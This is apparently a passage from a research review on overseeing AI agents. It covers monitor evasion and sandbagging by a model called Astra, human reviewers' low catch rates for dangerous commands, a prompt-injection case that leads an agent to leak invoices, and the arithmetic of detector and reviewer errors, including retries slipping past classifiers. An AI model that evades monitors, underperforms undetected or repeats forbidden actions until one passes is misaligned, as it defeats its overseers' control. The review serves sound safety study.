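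This source of evidence may be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

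OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such instructed tests, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. But readability also decreased in the company's standard evaluations, according to the passage of its system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

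OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to read rather than because it behaves better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

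Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's "looped" design, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several outside experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Confessions might then become more valuable, since Barak and colleagues found that they work even for models that write no reasoning.

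### Planted and unplanned faults

Almost all these success rates come from faults that researchers created deliberately, because they can count misses only if they know which faults are present. When an auditor finds nothing in a model that wasn't given a fault, the model may have no fault or the auditor may have missed one that arose naturally.

But planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's internal states, whereas a fault that develops over all of training could be more diffuse. Shenoy and colleagues saw a related effect in two models, which described a behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when it was planted after the adapter was trained, but only 8% to 10% of the time when it was already part of the original model. However, the AuditBench models were specially trained to deny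 their behaviour. Models with natural faults might not have had such training, so some natural faults could be easier to find.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested unplanned changes directly in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and published online. They used 1,523 harmful requests to measure whether each model had become more or less willing to comply than the model it came from. They then asked each model whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category, such as fraud or cyberattacks. The table gives the share of correct answers for fine-tuned models that the detectors had not seen in training.

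| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Probe of internal states | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Adapter shown what fine-tuning changed | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

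Without special training, the models did worse than the 33% expected from random guessing. The best adapter beat a fixed answer by 7 or 8 points in three of the four columns and by less than a point in the fourth. Accuracy makes the fixed answer look better than it is, because a fixed answer can never identify the less common outcomes. When each outcome has equal weight, the adapters and probes all beat it. These results are still weak for a tool meant to warn developers about unexpected changes.

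The study shows that researchers can get reliable labels for unplanned faults by measuring a model before and after training, but only for kinds of behaviour they already test. The tests here covered 13 categories of harmful request, so an unintended objective that affected none of them would have counted as no change.

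## Do models hand decisions over at the right moment, and do people then catch the error?

A coding agent can recognise that the user may not want a deletion and still go ahead, because it judges the risk too small to justify a question. Whether it should ask depends on how likely a mistake is and how the damage compares with the trouble of asking. If it does ask, the user may still approve the command without reading it.

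### When deferring is worth it

Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_l the smaller cost of a human review, which is mostly the reviewer's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and deferring costs c_l. Deferring is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

defer if p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If making an error is four times as bad as asking for a review, the agent should defer whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 99% if an error is a hundred times as bad as a review.

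*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does as well if the agent's confidence is accurate. It also proves that a constant bias in that confidence raises the expected loss. The same bias does more damage when the stakes are higher. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the agent will act alone on some cases where it is only 65% likely to be right, and its expected loss on those cases is 1.4 reviews, compared with 1 if it had asked. If an error is as bad as a hundred reviews, it will act alone on some cases where it is 89% likely to be right, with an expected loss of 11 reviews.

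This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption. If the reviewer is right with probability q, deferring costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the rule becomes

defer if p < q − c_l/c_w

If an error is weighted four times as heavily as a review, a model needs more than 75% confidence to act without review when the reviewer is always right, but only 55% when the reviewer is right 80% of the time. The off-switch game allowed for human error but put no penalty on asking, whereas this formula includes both. Shaikh's reviewer is a stronger language model, but the algebra is the same for a person.

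Shaikh also lets the agent decide whether to ask for a review while it is still working. Waiting can help, because the next step may settle the agent's doubts and make a review unnecessary. But he assumes that only the final answer can do harm, whereas an agent that deletes files as it works has to decide before each deletion.

The threshold descends from Chow's reject option for machines that read printed characters. Rejection had a fixed cost there, however well or badly somebody dealt with the rejected character afterwards. Research on "learning to defer" adds the human's own mistakes to the calculation. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the human handles each case. In the basic version, training minimises

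P(classifier keeps the case and is wrong) + P(human gets the case and is wrong)

If a radiologist is poor at reading one type of X-ray, the classifier can concentrate on that type, even if this makes it worse at X-rays she reads well. Designers can also limit the share of cases sent to her. Finding the best pair of classifier and deferral rule is computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair much better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair of simple linear rules exists. They also give an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximation that performs well in their experiments, so the practical obstacle is more often data, because training requires both the human's answers and the correct answers for many cases. Training also assumes that the human's accuracy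 doesn't depend on how many cases arrive or how the system presents them.

### Do language models follow the rule?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions. Each model predicted, for example, whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic. It then chose to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. Each case included a sentence on how reliable a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

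| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

The prompts didn't say how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. The last column applies the formula in reverse to show how serious an error would have to be for each model's behaviour to make sense. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would, without being told, get an agent that acts as if errors were about a fifth as serious. Model size didn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.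 A threshold above 100% comes from extending a straight line through the data, and means that the model usually escalated even when its stated accuracy was very high.

The researchers then left out the sentence about reliability to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects escalation in the same way as a stated percentage. Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loans and up to 27 points too high for some comments.

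Both models that the researchers tried to correct improved most when they were told that an error cost four times as much as a review and were also allowed to reason before deciding. The table shows how often they chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
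| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation by converting the stated accuracy to an error rate, multiplying that by the relative cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of a review. With the standard wording, the model then chose correctly in 100% of cases, including predictions about films, which its training had not covered. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. That average overstates the model's performance because it covers errors costing from 2 to 50 times as much as a review, and at the extremes almost any accuracy estimate leads to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for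 random guessing.

The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own chance of being right, which the experiment supplied. In the branch-cleanup case, nobody tells the agent that users who write "old branches" mean only local ones 60% of the time, so it has to estimate this from the request and its surroundings. The accuracy stated in the experiment also described a whole group of cases, so a model could score perfectly without noticing anything unusual about a particular case.

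The tasks were predictions with two possible answers and a recorded outcome, so they resemble unintended actions more than disagreements about values. Six of the models also predicted which group a driver would want an autonomous car to save in an unavoidable crash. They escalated 68% to 98% of these dilemmas, and removing the stated accuracy made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognise that such questions have no correct answer. The evidence is mixed, since several of these models escalate nearly everything. Qwen3.5-9B's result is more informative, because it escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though it predicted 61% of the choices correctly, above its usual threshold of 56%.

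### Does intervening help?

A system that predicts failures accurately may still be unable to prevent them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail, and it did so accurately (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, one version of the system undid the agent's last step and another warned the agent. On questions that require several steps of research, undoing steps cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, and warnings cut it slightly more. Both interventions disrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

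Let f be the share of tasks an agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

f × r − (1 − f) × d

so intervention helps only if f is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial with simulated household chores, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the chores, so intervening helped slightly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before turning such a system on.

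Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, examine why a good forecast of failure may not be enough to decide when to hand over. They replayed an agent's attempts at similar chores up to a given point, then tried each option: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert or giving up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in the 48% where even the expert could no longer succeed. Improving the forecast's calibration did not help, because it did not separate these two groups.

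Training the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out did help. In a test on 300 new chores, with GPT-5.4 taking over from a weaker agent, this monitor handed over 35% of the time instead of 48%, and the success rate was 45% instead of 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

Shaikh argues, by contrast, that improving calibration matters more than improving the rule for handing over. The disagreement arises because his model assumes the reviewer has the same chance of success on every case, so only the agent's chance of failure varies. Zhang and colleagues' expert can rescue some attempts and not others, which is closer to how a human reviewer performs. The user who asked for a branch cleanup can say what she meant, but she may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar script is safe. A detector based only on risk would send her both questions.

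These experiments measure whether an agent completes its task, and neither used human reviewers. Interrupting a deletion also does less harm than interrupting a chain of reasoning, because the user can approve the deletion a minute later. So there is still a case for asking before irreversible actions, provided the reviewer can recognise the bad ones.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six of the 116 it missed.

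The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which made them easier to catch for a classifier that in March had missed 17% of real overreach. The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands without reading them, but weaker evidence of how often programmers do so in their own projects.

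Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan because they want a better one rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that users pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that requests to approve a single command, the most common kind, also give people the least information.

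According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, means approving whatever that script contains.

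Other experiments found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did.

| Reviewers and task | Share of requests that were conflicts | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: testers approving commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, brief description of the action | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan: non-programmers approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, summary of the consequences | 50% | 75.8% |

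The third row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Approval varied greatly between actions. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a person can welcome a call they never asked for.

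Yan also tested something close to an ideal detector with a second group, using a model that let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so sparing them eight unnecessary questions did not make them better reviewers. A third group set rules in advance for matters such as spending and deletion, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. That figure is high partly because the people who most wanted to forbid an action had often chosen "never" and so weren't asked. But the group as a whole also blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, less than either of the other groups.

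### Rare conflicts and frequent requests

The catch rates in the table are lowest where conflicts were rarest. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but psychologists have found the same pattern in radiology and airport baggage screening. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, although the images were drawn from the same set.

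Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Because the students were wrong about the rare cells slightly more often than right, a majority vote of seven did worse than one student. The effect would be much stronger with reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If three such reviewers made mistakes independently, a majority vote would stop only 5%. Letting any one of them block a command would stop about 36%, but would also block more harmless commands.

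Epping and colleagues found two ways to reduce misses in a field experiment on an online platform for labelling medical images. About 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in practice images with known answers and told people whether they had got them right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Similarly, a company could place fake conflicts among the requests its reviewers see and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also proposes planting flaws, but to measure how many get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage, from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to the review and from the review to the repair, because a correct verdict is of little use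 after the damage is done.

A detector that filters out harmless cases can send people fewer requests, with conflicts making up a larger share of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request. In the model, asking about more actions can make a system less safe, and asking about everything is not the safest policy. This is a simulation, but Anthropic's figures show how large the effect could be. If fewer requests kept reviewers' catch rate at 17% instead of 5%, a detector could let about 70% of conflicts through unreviewed and reviewers would still catch as many as before. Yan's second group is a reason for caution, although a session of about ten minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

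Systems that learn from past approvals could make the problem worse. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or under pressure to finish. A system that treated those clicks as the user's preferences would learn to stop asking about actions that nobody had examined.

### What to tell the reviewer

Whether people catch an error also depends on what they see when a request arrives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the file's history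 shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events approved 32.5%, and those who saw a summary that arranged the same facts around a sentence stating what the action would do approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the summary, the typical decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Reviewers who face hundreds of requests a day may not spend twice as long on each one.

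The system can also tell people that it was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. All the photographs had been too difficult for a model to classify. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% when told that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing this made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this explanation.

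Showing people the model's own guess made them less accurate. When the guess was wrong and people weren't told that the model had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. An agent that asks permission can't easily avoid this, because the action it proposes is its guess. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact effects would carry over to other tasks or to more expert reviewers.

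Their results also support Critch and Krueger's worry that reviewers will receive the hardest cases. Individual volunteers had labelled 96% of the wider collection correctly, while participants labelled only 58.4% of the deferred photographs correctly. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people and the researchers had chosen the deferred photographs so that the model was wrong about half of them. But people and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's guess, participants were right about 66% of the photographs the model got right and only 51% of those it got wrong.

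Experts also struggle to catch errors when nothing looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when it made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. In those cases, some ran tests that could not have revealed the defect, or misread evidence that did reveal it.

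## What error rates could the design tolerate?

A detector that misses 17% of conflicts may be good enough for an agent that tidies a scratch folder but far too weak for one that manages a production database. To decide which error rates are acceptable, designers have to combine the detector's errors with the reviewer's and weigh the result against the harm a conflict would cause.

### Combining the error rates

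Let b be the base rate of conflicts, m the detector's miss rate, f its false-alarm rate and h the reviewer's catch rate. The design stops a conflict only if the detector flags it, which has probability 1 − m, and the reviewer then rejects it, which has probability h. If every flagged action reaches the reviewer in time,

share of actions that are conflicts and go through = b[1 − (1 − m)h]

With a perfect detector, m is zero and the share is still b(1 − h).

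Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which one in 1,000 is a conflict, and the detector has a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. On average, it flags 8.3 of the 10 conflicts and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so the reviewer receives about 48 requests, of which about one in six is a real conflict. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flagged conflicts, about 2.5 conflicts go through: 1.7 missed by the detector and 0.8 missed by the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, about 8.9 go through, and a perfect detector would reduce that only to 8.6.

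| Conflicts that go through, out of 10 | Perfect detector | Misses 17% | Misses 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Reviewer catches 90% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.7 |

These inputs come from different settings, so the results don't describe any real product. The 17% comes from Anthropic's 52 selected cases of overreach, the 0.4% from its employees' ordinary work, the 13.6% from its paid testers and the 81% from the stress test by Ji and colleagues. The 90% and the base rate are assumptions. The base rate strongly affects what share of the reviewer's flags are real. If one action in 100 were a conflict, about two flags in three would be real; at one in 10,000, only one in 50 would be.

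The formula multiplies 1 − m by h, so improving the weaker of the two helps more. If the detector misses 17% and the reviewer catches 13.6%, raising the reviewer's catch rate by one percentage point stops about as many extra conflicts as lowering the detector's miss rate by six points.

Some evidence from real use agrees with the direction of the model's result. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The ratio is 2.6, whereas it should be about 5 if auto mode lets through 17% of conflicts and people approving every command let through 86%. The comparison is rough, because it covers only flagged sessions and because people who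 choose auto mode may use the agent for different work.

### The cost of false alarms

Let K be the cost of a conflict that goes through, measured in reviews. If a review takes half a minute, 10 reviews are five minutes' work and 1,000 are a working day. Each flagged conflict costs one review and saves hK on average, while each false alarm costs one review and saves nothing. Deferring is therefore better than letting the agent act alone as long as

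f < b(1 − m)(hK − 1)/(1 − b)

With a base rate of one in 1,000, a miss rate of 17% and a reviewer catch rate of 90%, the design can tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7% if the harm from a conflict equals the burden of 10 reviews, and about 75% if it equals the burden of 1,000. If the reviewer's catch rate is 13.6%, the limits fall to 0.03% and 11%. Asking this reviewer isn't worthwhile if the harm is less than the burden of about seven reviews, even with no false alarms.

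The 75% limit is too high to use as a target, because a detector with that false-alarm rate would send the reviewer about 7,500 requests for every 10,000 actions, and people who see many requests stop reading them. If the catch rate fell to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, the limit would be about 4%.

Auto mode's two-stage classifier illustrates this trade-off. In 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would flag about one more conflict than the full classifier and about 810 more harmless actions. If a human reviewed the flags and caught 90% of the flagged conflicts in either case, each additional conflict stopped would take about 870 extra reviews. If those extra reviews lowered the reviewer's catch rate below 80%, using the fast filter alone would let more conflicts through than using the full classifier.

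Designers can avoid much of this problem by having the system block flagged actions without asking anyone. In the example, only the 1.7 conflicts that the detector misses would then go through, fewer than with any human reviewer who sometimes approves a bad action. The system would also block 40 harmless actions. These false alarms do little harm in auto mode, where Anthropic describes the effect of each one as a single retry.

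Retries also give an agent more chances to get a bad action past the classifier. If an agent tried three different ways of doing the same forbidden thing before auto mode called in a human, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

### The tolerable miss rate

A design can be worth its cost and still let through more harm than anyone would accept. Suppose that people will tolerate conflicts going through in at most a share t of all actions. Rearranging the first formula gives

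m ≤ 1 − (1 − t/b)/h

If t is one in a million and b is one in 1,000, the detector can miss at most 0.1% of conflicts, even with perfect reviewers. A miss rate of 17% is 170 times that limit. With a perfect detector, the reviewers would likewise have to catch at least 99.9% of conflicts.

Lowering the base rate is the other way to reach the target. With a 17% miss rate and a 90% catch rate, the design would let through no more than one conflict per million actions if the agent attempted one only about once in 250,000 actions. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests how much the agent's own behaviour can contribute. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. These attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no permission checks and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer switched on. Against Anthropic's latest models,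 they succeeded 0.09% of the time with no checks and never in 720 attempts with auto mode. The reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, but the rate against Anthropic's models was far lower even without a reviewer. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test also covered only attacks, and an agent that resists them may still be overeager.

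Even a low error rate can make at least one miss likely over many actions. A detector that misses 17% of conflicts has about a 53% chance of missing at least one of the first four it meets, because 1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53. If one action in 1,000 involves a conflict, an agent would reach its fourth conflict after about 4,000 actions. After 20 conflicts, the chance of at least one miss is about 98%. Even if the limit is one missed conflict per million actions, there is still a 63% chance of at least one miss over a million actions.

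### Correlated misses

The 53% figure depends on each miss being independent of the others. Suppose instead that a detector always misses certain kinds of conflict, which make up 17% of the total, and always catches the rest. If four conflicts are of the same kind, the chance of at least one miss falls to 17%, but a detector that misses one will miss all four. The average number of misses is the same as before.

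Whether misses are independent matters for a company that runs many copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 copies each meet a conflict on the same day. If the copies miss conflicts independently, about 170 conflicts would get through. If all the conflicts are of the same kind, there is an 83% chance that none gets through and a 17% chance that all 1,000 do. The company might be able to repair 170 damaged systems in a day but not 1,000.

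Real detectors probably lie between these extremes. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent. Users make similar remarks in many sessions, so similar misses are likely to recur.

Correlation also limits what a second detector can add. Two detectors that each miss 17% of conflicts would both miss only 2.9% if their misses were independent, but if they always missed the same cases, the second would add nothing. Counts from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers give some idea of how much the errors of people and a classifier overlap. The testers stopped 137 (14.6%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected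 would have reduced the share that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. These counts are small and come from inattentive reviewers, so a careful expert might add more.

Designers can reduce the overlap between detectors' errors by giving each detector different information. In auto mode, one layer scans web pages and files for hidden instructions, while another, the classifier, never receives this material. Text that deceives the agent therefore can't deceive the classifier directly. The agent and the classifier may still share other weaknesses. In March 2026 the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic was using one Claude model to check another, and models with similar training may well misread a vague request in the same way.

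### Harm that cannot be undone

The calculation with K treats one loss of 1,000 reviews as equal to 1,000 losses of one review. That is reasonable if people can recover from the large loss. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes they can. Theorists usually judge an agent by its average regret, which is the average amount per step by which its results fall short of a good policy's. An agent can make any number of mistakes and still pass this test if the mistakes become rare enough.

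Where harm is irreparable, they multiply instead of averaging. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened yet, is p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of avoiding it altogether is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

In the example with a 17% miss rate and a 90% catch rate, no conflict gets through in 99.97% of actions. But if every conflict that did get through were irreparable, the agent would have about an 8% chance of completing 10,000 actions without a catastrophe.

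The harm from an irreversible action can also be hard to estimate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early one can limit later corrections, so the harm includes everything that follows from it. An agent that submits a form based on an unchecked assumption may then take several sensible steps that all depend on the mistake.

Reversibility has the opposite effect. Suppose a company keeps backups and can undo 99% of the conflicts that go through. If it wants at most one permanent loss in a million actions, it can let through one conflict in 10,000 actions. With perfect reviewers, the tolerable miss rate then rises from 0.1% to 10%. Spending money on backups may therefore achieve more than spending it on the detector. But somebody has to notice the damage while it can still be repaired, so relying on backups adds another detection step with its own miss rate.

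Claude Code already treats actions differently according to how easily people can reverse them. Edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier, partly because, according to Anthropic, the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. But the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This fixed rule means the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which it often gets wrong.

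Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is good only if they review much more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

### Can an agent learn when to ask?

An agent that asks about everything is of little use, so several researchers have tried to prove that an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent either acts or asks a mentor at each step, and the mentor shows it what she would do. The agent never learns how risky an action was. It should end up almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero.

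Their first result is that this is impossible in general. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000, and the answer for one section reveals nothing about the rest. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent with roughly a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would have avoided with certainty.

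The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for an agent to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The second, called "local generalization", is that an action the mentor chose in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action she would choose there. Formally, the difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

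The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether she has chosen that action in a situation close to the current one. If she has, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks her. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check keeps each one from being very dangerous. Together they bring the total risk beyond the mentor's towards zero as the number of steps grows.

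*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also achieve something. These agents' actions change which situations arise later, sometimes permanently. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent can learn where an action leads only by trying it. With a mentor and assumptions like those above, the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero, and it never needs a reset.

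The agent needs to recognise an unfamiliar situation, not a conflict with human values. That may be easier, depending on what counts as similar. The later paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the two as alike. In the branch-cleanup case, a local branch and a shared branch have almost the same name, but deleting one does far more harm than deleting the other.

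Learning can also be extremely slow. In the later paper's bound for avoiding catastrophe, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Halving that share takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10. This is an upper bound, so a real agent might learn faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

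Finally, the guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Their mentor has an advantage over a user who clicks "allow", because she chooses the action herself and so can't approve a bad proposal without thinking about it, but this presumably takes her longer.

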